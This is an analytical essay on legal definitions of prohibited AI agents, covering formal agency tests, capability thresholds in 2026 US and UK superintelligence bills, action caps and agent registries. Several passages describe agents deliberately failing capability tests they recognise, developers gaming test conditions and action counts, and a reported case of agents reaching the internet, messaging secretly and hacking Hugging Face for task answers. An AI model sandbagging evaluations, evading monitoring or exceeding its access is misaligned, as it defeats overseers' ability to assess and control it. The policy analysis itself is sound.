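Bengio and colleagues also argue that a hidden agenda is unlikely to arise by itself because the system favours short theories. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But that calculation describes ideal reasoning, which a real neural network only approximates. They acknowledge this gap and want more research on it.

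Parts of this would suit a statute. An inspector could send the same query twice, a week apart, and compare the results, or search the training records for any reward that depended on outside events. The absence of goals would be much harder to use as a legal test. By their definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and a classifier has such a preference if its developer gives one class twice the weight of another. That seems to cover a cancer-screening program weighted to avoid missing tumours.

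A more serious difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, is that a user can turn the predictor into a planner from outside. Suppose a scaffold gives the predictor a description of a skilled buyer who has six weeks to stock a café as cheaply as possible, and requests the probability of each action the buyer might take next. The scaffold carries out the most likely action, adds the result to the description and repeats the request. The predictor still stores nothing between requests and returns only probabilities, but the scaffold holds the goal and the memory. Together they form a long-horizon purchasing assistant that nobody has to approve, and an inspector who examined only the predictor would pass it.

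Bengio and colleagues' remedy is a second Scientist AI that estimates the harm each question or answer could cause and blocks it above a set threshold. This could work well on a company's own servers, but it would not restrain someone who had a copy of the model and deleted the guardrail. Deleting it is one of several ways users can build planners after training. The group adds that legislation and treaties are needed as well as technical measures. Adopting the design would therefore not spare a legislature from having to regulate its use.

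In the April talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) presented the design as a possible path towards building safe agents, not purely as an alternative to them.

### Formal tests of agency

A regulator might hope for a mathematical test when neither a system's design nor its stated purpose settles whether it is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a causal test, which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

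A thermostat switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20°C. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat will switch the unit on at 18°C and leave it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat is not an agent, because its rule stays the same even though its action now has the opposite effect. But its designers would have reversed the rule if they had known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

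If an agent is defined as a system that would adapt its policy to a different environment, the training process of most reinforcement learning systems is an agent. The finished policy generally is not, because it can no longer adapt once training ends. A ban that applied this test only to finished products could therefore exempt a dangerous system because its developer had frozen it, while a ban that included the creation process could cover a thermostat.

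The test is more useful for agents built on language models, which can often adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues note that experiments are cheap in software simulations. An inspector could put the purchasing assistant on a mock grocer's site where the "add" and "remove" buttons have swapped functions. A fixed script would keep pressing "add", while a language model would probably detect that the basket was shrinking and switch buttons. The inspector would learn which products adapt to consequences, and so perhaps which need a licence. The test would not identify prohibited products, since even the harmless base version should switch buttons. An agent could also recognise the mock site, as Cohen fears, and press the wrong button on purpose.

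MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. Their measure shows how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example a mouse can go left or right, sees which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score, in natural logarithms, is

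(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

The scores add up over successive choices, so whether an agent exceeds a legal limit could depend on how many choices it has made. If a bill prohibited scores above 5, a perfect mouse would be legal after seven choices (4.85) and illegal after eight (5.55). Dividing by the number of choices would fix this, but the mouse would then have the highest possible score for finding cheese. In a small simulated grid, MacDermott and colleagues also found that the score for the intended goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was weaker evidence of trying. An agent with an easy but harmful goal could therefore score low.

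The result also depends on what the inspector measures. Any fully predictable system gets the maximum score when measured on its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. For the purchasing assistant, an inspector could measure the contents of the basket or the size of the bill. If the assistant was instead working to control the user's email account and the inspector didn't measure that, the score could be misleadingly low. The inspector must also run many alternative policies in the system's environment, which is possible with a grid but hardly with the internet.

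One of their theorems shows that, under certain conditions, a system that pursues an outcome next week must look at least as goal-directed towards the steps that lead there tomorrow. An inspector therefore wouldn't have to wait ten years to find evidence of a ten-year goal. But the early evidence may not show whether the goal ends tomorrow or in ten years, which an inspector would need to know to enforce a ban on long-term planning.

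*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both MacDermott and colleagues' definition and attempts to find goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Abel, Barreto and colleagues make a broader argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer can decide each of these only after making a further choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. For example, one observer might draw the boundary around a thermostat alone, while another might include the heater. Even a broken thermostat, stuck on a setting of 20°, could count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°.

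Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. It seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't make a legal definition impossible. Speed also depends on a reference frame, and traffic law measures it relative to the road. A statute can likewise define "system" as the model together with its scaffold, its stored notes and any software that carries out its outputs. An inspector could then assess the café planner again. If the statute doesn't specify the frame, each developer will choose a favourable one.

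In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph propose measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence. A regulator who did so would still have to specify the frame first and then defend it in court.

### Bump stocks and the machine-gun ban

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) shows what can happen when a court has to choose how to frame the question. The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". With a semiautomatic rifle, the shooter has to release and re-engage the trigger between shots.

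A bump stock is an accessory that lets a rifle slide back and forth. The shooter keeps one finger still on a ledge and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. Recoil throws the rifle back, which releases the trigger, and the forward pressure then bumps the trigger into the finger again. Courthouse News reported a government estimate that a semiautomatic weapon fires about 60 rounds a minute, and put the rate with a bump stock at 400 to 800.

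The federal firearms agency, the ATF, decided more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used such rifles to kill 58 people and wound more than 500. The agency reversed its position the following year and ordered owners to destroy or surrender their bump stocks within 90 days or face prosecution. Michael Cargill surrendered two and sued.

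He won by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the trigger still completes a separate function for every shot, however fast the shots come. He added that the rifle does not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward. The government objected that this reading made the ban easy to evade. The majority answered that the ban is still useful without covering bump stocks, because it covers ordinary machine guns.

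Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the case was not hard, because the shooter pulls the trigger once and the rifle then keeps firing "without any human input beyond maintaining forward pressure". An ordinary machine gun also needs continuous pressure on the trigger, and it is difficult to see why Congress in 1934 would have cared which hand applied it. Her reading fits the purpose of the law much better. But the majority had a good reply on consistency, which was that a skilled shooter can bump fire a rifle with no accessory at all, and the government agreed that a plain rifle is not a machine gun. The ATF had also given owners the majority's reading for years, which matters when the penalty is criminal.

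According to The Trace (2024), the justices mainly disagreed about whether the statute concerned the shooter's pull of the trigger or the mechanical working of the gun. In Abel and colleagues' terms, the justices used different frames, and the text did not clearly rule out either.

An AI statute could fail in the same way if it prohibited any system that carries out more than one day's plan "automatically on a single request". A developer could make the agent stop each evening and display a "continue" button, and the customer could leave a paperweight on the Enter key. Under the majority's approach, each press would begin a new request. Under Sotomayor's, the customer would have made only one request, and the paperweight would be equivalent to the shooter's forward pressure on the rifle. A drafter who prefers her result should write it into the text, for example by stating that restarting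 work on the same goal does not count as a new request.

General wording about conversion might not help. The 1934 Act, as amended, also covers parts intended to convert a weapon into a machine gun, but that clause relies on the same definition, so a part is not covered if the gun still fires only one shot each time the trigger works. According to Townhall, the majority said Congress could have defined machine guns by rate of fire instead. The equivalent for AI would be to define prohibited agents by what they can do.

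Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, wrote that Congress would have to amend the law to outlaw bump stocks, the ABA Journal reported. Within days of the Las Vegas shooting, members of Congress had introduced bills to do so, but none had become law when the Court ruled more than six years later.

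## Defining prohibited agents by what they are able to do

A capability-based definition prohibits a system for what it can do, regardless of how a developer built it or how many times a person prompted it. Two bills from September 2026, one in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament, take this approach to artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Neither is likely to pass, but drafting them meant deciding which abilities to ban and what would count as having them.

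### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A system counts as superintelligent if it passes either a test that compares it with people or a test of its power over them.

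The first test changed between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the day of the announcement, applied the test to abilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That would include AI that is only as good as people, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

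The bill is narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the published text as covering a system that surpasses human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also reports that the bill uses the word "exceeds". The objection that the bill bans human-level AI therefore no longer applies to its wording.

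Every model is better at some tasks than others, so whether it beats humans at "most" cognitive tasks depends on who draws up the list. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks, and a model beats the typical adult at 70 of them but a specialist at only 30. The model is superintelligent, and therefore prohibited, if "human" means the typical adult, but it is legal if "human" means a specialist. The regulator could also change the result by counting legal drafting as fifteen tasks instead of one. A developer who could face 20 years in prison would want to know the task list and the human standard before training begins.

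For separating services from agents, the larger problem is that the first test ignores whether a system acts at all. A model that surpassed people in most fields would be illegal even if it answered one question at a time and then stopped. Drexler's bounded services would be legal only while each stayed narrow, and building a good enough version of Bengio's Scientist AI, which only reports probabilities, would be a crime.

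The first test could also miss the kind of agent that prompted the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a task they had been set, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An agent has to be good at hacking and at working with other agents to do that, but it could be worse than most people at everything else, including law and medicine, and the test would then not cover it.

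The second test comes closer to describing an agent. It covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity, and the introduced version adds the destruction of humanity. A system that only answers questions can't execute a plan, at least not by itself. But nobody could prosecute a developer after a system had disempowered or destroyed humanity, so a court would have to infer the ability from lesser feats. The summary's wording also covers "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Plenty of software could undermine a government slightly, for instance by flooding an agency with fake letters. A court would probably read "undermining" in light of the words about humanity, but the text doesn't specify this.

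Accounts of the bill differ on a third group of systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these as a warning sign to watch for. Officials could use warning signs to decide which systems to examine, but if the characteristics are grounds for prohibition, the bill already covers many products, since a chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive humans.

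Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The press release from Sanders's office gives grounds for this objection. In it, Casar describes existing models as too powerful to control properly and calls for an immediate ban on AI that is too powerful to control. But he has also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. These positions are compatible only if the bill's definition distinguishes the AI he would ban from the AI he would allow, which a list of traits like deception cannot do.

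Alongside the ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The threshold is easy to apply because developers can count operations, but the count only loosely predicts what a system can do.

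### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

In the sponsors' summary, the first test covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. The bill's final wording may differ, but any capability-based ban needs something like this phrase. Otherwise a developer could train a superhuman model, train it further to refuse the hardest tasks, and sell it legally. A customer with a copy of the model could then undo the extra training.

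The word "easily" does not specify how much time, money or skill is allowed. Suppose that connecting a model to a web browser takes a programmer an afternoon, retraining it on a few thousand examples costs $500, and another month of large-scale training costs $50 million. The first two are easy for almost anyone in the business. The third is easy for a company with a data centre but impossible for a hobbyist, so the same model could be illegal for its developer to hold and legal for its customers. A statute would have to set figures like these and specify whose skill and budget count.

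American gun law has used a similar phrase for decades. Its definition of a machine gun includes a weapon that "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically, and in 1973 a federal appeals court held that this included a gun that would take a full working day in a well-equipped machine shop to restore. Courts can evidently apply such wording case by case. But modifying a model gets cheaper as tools improve, while a gun stays equally hard to restore over time. A developer might release a model when unlocking a banned ability costs $50 million, and two years later somebody might publish a way to do it for $500.

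The phrase also makes the law worse at separating services from agents. If a model is one easy modification away from a prohibited system, the model is itself prohibited, along with the letter-translation product that runs on it. A legislature that worries about copies leaking may accept that result, but one that wants to keep the services probably shouldn't, unless it limits the phrase to models that outsiders can obtain and modify.

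### A British test based on power over the state

The British bill makes no comparison with people. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the draft with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The group published it on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it the next day. The government will not back the bill, though ministers are "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Sobel wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security priority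 and to raise it when Britain chairs the G20 next year.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). Developing such a system deliberately or recklessly could bring life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

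A test for specific dangerous abilities has two advantages over a comparison with human performance. It doesn't require lawmakers to choose which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison. It is also tied to the feared harm, so a model doesn't become illegal just by getting better at chess, tax law and poetry.

However, the definition requires neither general intelligence nor independent action. Suppose somebody trains a program that can only find ways to disable police radio networks, but can do so across the whole country, and a person chooses every target. It would arguably still be a superintelligent system under the draft, which requires an "AI system" only to be able to adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Banning the program may be a good idea, but it is a narrow AI service rather than an autonomous agent.

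At the highest level of capability, the definition has the same evidential problem as the second American test, because an inspector can't have a system fight the army to find out whether it would win. ControlAI deals with this by restricting "precursors", which are easier to observe, and enforcement would rely mostly on those clauses.

### Acting "independently" and with "material autonomy"

The draft lists four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". This means the system can do so when human involvement is nominal or perfunctory, when people merely supply resources, access or labour at its direction, or when they otherwise lack meaningful control over the material steps.

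This is careful drafting. The paperweight on the Enter key counts as perfunctory involvement, and so does a customer's ten seconds to object to a basket of groceries. The wording about labour would cover an agent that hires people to carry parcels or open bank accounts for it. An American court following the majority in the bump-stock case would find it much harder to treat such people as "human input", because the text specifies what kind of input doesn't count.

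But the test is whether the system *could* work without meaningful control, and a product that always requires approval may well contain a model that could. The approval step would then be legally irrelevant. The developer of the base purchasing assistant, which submits every basket to its user for approval, would be in the same position as the developer of the version that submits none.

Having a precursor skill is not an offence. But section 7 treats activities "designed to produce a material improvement" in one as designed to facilitate superintelligence, which carries a sentence of up to life. The financial skill includes directing assets sufficient to acquire "services, personnel or other resources". Read literally, that covers a purchasing assistant that buys groceries with its owner's money, and an engineer who made it much better at managing the budget would be at risk. The draft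 requires a precursor skill to be a sign of approaching superintelligence, and the engineer could argue that skill with a grocery budget is not. A bank that trained an agent to trade shares profitably would find that argument harder to make, and the draft rules out any defence based on the benefits of the work.

Computer security raises the same difficulty. The banned skill is gaining *unauthorised* access, but a company that tests its clients' defences with their permission trains its agents in the same techniques. Permission depends on the job and doesn't change what an agent is able to do.

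"Material autonomy" belongs to a separate prohibition, on automating AI research. A system has it if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before "each material stage". So a company may let an AI propose experiments if somebody approves the plan before each stage begins.

The material-autonomy clause makes human approval matter but sets no standard for its quality. A tired researcher could approve forty plans in a minute, and the clause seems to accept that, although ControlAI treats such approval as worthless for the precursor skills. Developers would also make the initial decision about where one "material stage" ends and the next begins, and they would have an interest in long stages. The simplest repair would be to add the wording about nominal and perfunctory involvement to the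 material-autonomy clause.

### The presumption of recklessness

Developers often don't plan the abilities their models acquire. Suppose a company trains a model on a large collection of computer manuals to answer customers' questions about broadband, and the model also turns out to be much better than its predecessor at breaking into networks. The company didn't intend that, so the prosecution would have to show reckless disregard.

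Under ControlAI's draft, this has two parts. First, there must have been a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence. Second, the company must have ignored that risk, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same expertise and resources would not have. If the work materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes the first part but not the second.

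A separate clause can fill that gap. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour in training. If the broadband company skipped the filtering, and the omission was materially connected with the risk, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. If the company took all the prescribed precautions, the prosecution would have to prove unreasonable conduct in the ordinary way, and the court would consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the company had ignored warnings or test results.

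The prescribed precautions are the most useful part of the draft for a developer, because they turn a ban on an unpredictable result into duties that a company can follow and an inspector can check. The presumption about risk is the draft's weak point. Successive models tend to improve at many things together, so most new general-purpose models would probably trigger the presumption, and it would then no longer distinguish dangerous projects from routine ones.

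### What a capability test measures

All these provisions depend on somebody finding out what a system can do. A capability test records what a system did on certain tasks, with certain tools, in a limited number of attempts. But a ban on an ability covers what the system could do for a person who tried hard. An agent that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into that network, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't.

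Effort is one reason. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking in on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

An agent that can break into a system in about 5% of attempts will probably fail a test with a single attempt, but a criminal who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in. An agent that succeeds 3% of the time would still fail 100 attempts in a row in about one of every 21 such tests, so 100 straight failures can't rule out a success rate that is good enough for an attacker. More computing time, better instructions and a little extra training can also raise the success rate per attempt.

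Tools matter for the same reason. A model may fail to work out an attack without tools but succeed with a code editor and a network scanner. Even testing with a well-chosen scaffold, such as those METR uses to estimate time horizons, only gives a lower limit on what the model could do with a better one. A statute would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. It would then prohibit only systems that succeed under those conditions, so a system that needed slightly more help would be legal.

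A ban also reverses the developer's incentives. Companies normally work hard to get high scores, but if a high score meant prison, a company would have reason to test with poor tools and few attempts, or to train the model to fail anything resembling a known test.

ControlAI anticipated this. Its draft would let inspectors demand access to a system, test it themselves and prevent the developer from watching the evaluation or keeping the detailed results. Secret tests are much harder to train against, but they don't help if a system recognises the test and fails on purpose, which was Cohen's worry about simulations. The better a system understands its situation, the weaker its failures are as evidence that it lacks an ability, so the test is least reliable for the systems the law most needs to identify.

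Secrecy would also cause problems in court. Under the draft, the Home Secretary may publish only high-level or aggregated conclusions from these evaluations, and never enough to reveal the methods. A defendant facing life imprisonment would want to know how many attempts the agent had, what tools it used and whether a person helped it. Prosecutors would have to either disclose these details, which would teach other developers how to pass, or ask a jury to convict on a test that nobody outside the government had examined. The draft sensibly treats the results of officially prescribed evaluation methods as evidence of a material improvement, but not as conclusive evidence. Who bears the burden of proof will often decide such a case, because a developer can almost never prove that a system lacks an ability.

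### When ordinary products reach the threshold

Like a limit on METR's time horizon, a fixed threshold of general ability covers more products as models improve. A law might prohibit any system that beats the typical adult at more than 75 of the 100 tasks on the regulator's list. If the model behind the base purchasing assistant beats the typical adult at 60, and each year's replacement adds six, the score after three years is 78. The law would then prohibit the assistant as a superintelligence, even though it still reaches only one grocer's site and its user still approves every basket. The company would have changed only the model, probably because the supplier withdrew the old one.

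A supporter of the ban might answer that somebody else could use the same model for something worse. That may be correct, but a legislature that accepts this argument gives up the services as well as the agents. If officials instead raise the limit whenever a popular product approaches it, the limit will just track what the industry builds.

A fixed threshold of training compute can also become too loose. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model trained three years from now with just under 10²⁵ operations would match a present model trained with eight times as many. The American pause would cover today's model but miss the later one. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more routine projects above 10²⁵. The British draft's test of power over the state is more stable, because an assistant doesn't acquire the power to defeat an army by ranking higher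 on a general list of tasks. But the draft's clauses on precursor skills apply to any material improvement, whatever the starting point, so they would affect ordinary products from the first day.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and a founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, offers a way to keep many of the services. He attributes the danger to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality (the breadth of tasks a system can handle) and high intelligence (how well it performs them compared with human experts). A driverless taxi is autonomous but narrow. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is extremely good at its task, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A brilliant general-purpose adviser that can't act without people lacks autonomy.

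His rules become stricter as the properties accumulate, with a separate tier for very large amounts of computation.

| System | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | None |
| Strong in one | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Registration before training, and an approved safety case and independent audits before deployment |
| Strong in all three | Official approval before training, and something close to a guarantee of safety and control before deployment |
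| Trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running at more than 10²⁰ a second | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Only the last tier is formally a ban. But nobody knows how to give the guarantee that the fourth tier requires, so for now a system with all three properties would be prohibited in effect.

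The training cap is 100 times the level at which the American pause begins. The second cap applies to running a system, which matters because a developer can get more out of a finished model by giving it more computing power. A system running at 10²⁰ operations a second would use 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days. Both caps are easy to state and fairly easy to check, and they serve as a backstop in case officials misjudge the three properties.

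This scheme restricts services much less than the Sanders–Casar bill does. A superhuman translator with deep knowledge of every field could be strong in generality and intelligence, so it would need a safety case, whereas the bill's first test could make it illegal. But the scheme also treats some dangerous systems more leniently. An agent that is superb at hacking and useless at everything else is strong in only two properties, however much damage it could do. Each property also needs its own cut-off, and requiring high scores on several at once can leave the category empty. For example, a combined limit on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades covered none of the four systems they had profiled.

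Leading models are already general, and many are expert at a wide range of tasks, so autonomy is increasingly the only property that keeps a lawful adviser out of the fourth tier. A regulator could judge autonomy by what a model would be able to do unaided once somebody put it in a suitable scaffold. Nearly every strong general model would then count as autonomous, and the translator would again be prohibited. Alternatively, the regulator could judge autonomy by what the product does as sold, including which steps a person has to approve. The translator would then be permitted, but the regulator would be applying a conduct-based test to the one property that decides whether a system is prohibited.

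## Defining prohibited agents by what they do and who approves it

A conduct-based definition can permit a purchasing assistant that asks its user to approve every purchase and prohibit a version that never asks, even if both run on the same model. The drafter then has to decide which actions the definition covers and what makes an approval genuine.

### A cap on consecutive actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, proposes limiting how many actions in a row an agent may take before a person has to intervene. He assumes that no single action is catastrophic, because designers choose what an agent can do and can leave out anything like launching a nuclear weapon. A few harmless actions in combination are probably harmless too, but nobody can be sure of that for thousands or millions of actions that an agent has chosen for their combined effect,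 so he would prohibit sequences of that length.

The limit would rise with experience. If there is good evidence that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions is very low-risk, a regulator may permit sequences of *T*. To see why, let *g*(*n*) be the unknown risk of *n* consecutive actions, scaled so that 0 or less is acceptable, and suppose that each extra action adds at most 1. If experience has shown that 1,000 actions score −1 or less, then

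*g*(1,001) ≤ *g*(1,000) + 1 ≤ 0,

so 1,001 actions are acceptable. Osogami uses 1,000 only as an illustration and doesn't recommend a number. He expects each type of agent to have its own limit.

The proposal is weakest in assuming that risk grows in small, even steps. An agent could spend 1,000 actions preparing a fraud and send the money on the 1,001st. Osogami's own example of an agent that behaves well until a set date also undermines the evidence, since a clean record may only mean that the date hasn't arrived. The process is also very slow. If each extra action required a month of evidence, going from 1,000 actions to 2,000 would take 83 years. Osogami wants it to be slow, but developers would press for larger steps, which need a larger margin of safety.

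Osogami prefers this measure to computing power because much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation after training. He thinks capping that later computation would work badly. Researchers know much less about how it affects ability than they do about computation during training. Several people can run the same agent in parallel, which makes it more likely that one copy finds a dangerous loophole. An agent can also save results from one run for use in another, so it is unclear where a run ends. Finally, an agent that finds a good plan after a long search can retrain its model to produce that plan in one step, with hardly any computation.

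Actions are easier to observe because the agent's own software has to issue them. Counting them also doesn't require anyone to judge whether the world is in a dangerous state, which is impractical when an agent works across the internet.

Under one version of the scheme, a developer would file a list of the actions its agent may take, the proposed limit and how to measure it, and evidence that action sequences below the limit are safe. An authority would then decide whether to allow deployment. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. Putting the counter in the scaffold seems safer, because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably tell when to hand control back.

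### What counts as an action

Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect something outside the agent, such as calls to other software or contact with people, and ignoring internal steps such as generating a word. That still leaves a lot to settle. Suppose a law caps agents at 20 consecutive unapproved actions, and each approval resets the count. A purchasing assistant stocks a café by running 300 searches, adding 80 items to baskets and making 20 payments. If *n* is the number of actions that count and *T* is the cap, the assistant must stop for approval ⌈*n*/*T*⌉ − 1 times, where the brackets mean rounding up.

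| What the law counts | Counted actions in the job | Stops for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 19 |
| Basket changes and payments | 100 | 4 |
| Payments only | 20 | 0 |

In the last case, the assistant can spend the café's entire budget without consulting anyone. The definition of an action matters much more here than whether the cap is 20 or 30.

Under Osogami's scheme, the developer proposes the definition of an action. Osogami argues that developers have an incentive to define actions in ways that let agents do useful work, but the same incentive also encourages them to make each action as large as possible. A developer could replace 80 basket changes with a single "submit shopping list" tool, and the regulator would have to notice that 80 changes now count as one action.

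The law must also specify what resets the count. If any human input is enough, the assistant could reset it every 20 actions by asking the user whether they would like a weekly report. A better rule would reset the count only after a person has seen and approved the next actions.

Even a well-drafted cap misses short sequences, such as the plane ticket purchase, and does little to limit large groups of agents if it applies to each agent separately. About 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). With a cap of 20 actions each, they could have taken about 14,000 actions before anyone had to approve one. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, in what he calls an action graph, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

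### The "electronic agent" in American contract law

US law already has a definition of an agent that depends on human review, but it would be far too broad for a ban. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "in whole or in part without review or action by an individual" at the time.

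A web shop's automatic order confirmation and a fixed script that reorders flour when a shelf is empty both meet this definition. The words "in part" probably extend it to the base purchasing assistant, since its user reviews the basket but not the searches that produced it.

The breadth does no harm in E-SIGN, which provides that a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Congress wanted to protect automated transactions in general, so it had little reason to exclude simple programs. But a criminal ban with the same wording would outlaw most online shopping.

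### Defining the permitted agent

A drafter can describe the acceptable agents instead of every dangerous one. Senator Mark Warner does this in the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which he released as a discussion draft in June and introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill's official title begins "To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". Its main purpose is to make large online platforms admit agents that their customers choose, and it does not ban any agents.

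The June draft calls a permitted agent a "custodial user agent". A user must have expressly authorised it to deal with a large platform on their behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to provide an interface through which these agents could shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as the user.

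In return, the agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee or lawyer:

- It must protect the user's data and not use it for advertising.
- It must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

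No contract or terms of service could waive these duties. Companies that offer agents, and people who run agents only for themselves, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents used the interfaces. The FTC could let companies register by self-certification, and it or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent could apparently start work before anyone had checked it. The FTC could later remove a company from the register if its agents broke the rules, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered companies.

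The draft also bars an agent from passing its authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" unless the user has specifically agreed and the recipient owes the same duties. The phrase "operated by another entity" could apply to the whole list, which would let a company divide a job among its own sub-agents without asking, or only to the last item, which would require the user's consent for every sub-agent. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary from Warner's office, doesn't settle the question.

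A ban on every agent outside this definition could still permit all five purchasing assistants, including the high-autonomy version. The definition concerns whether the user authorised the *agent*, and a user can do that once without approving any of its later actions. The term "scope-limited" sets no particular limit, so a written grant of access to the user's email and bank card might satisfy it.

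The duties would do more to restrain the assistant that buys an unwanted plane ticket, because the purchase violates the user's reasonable expectations. But that test is a standard, which the FTC would apply after the airline had taken the money. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that is much more expensive than they expected. The bill doesn't specify who bears the loss.

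The registry has some force because unregistered agents lose something valuable, but they may be able to get it another way. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. A ban would have to address them, because an agent that nobody would register is the kind that would use the browser.

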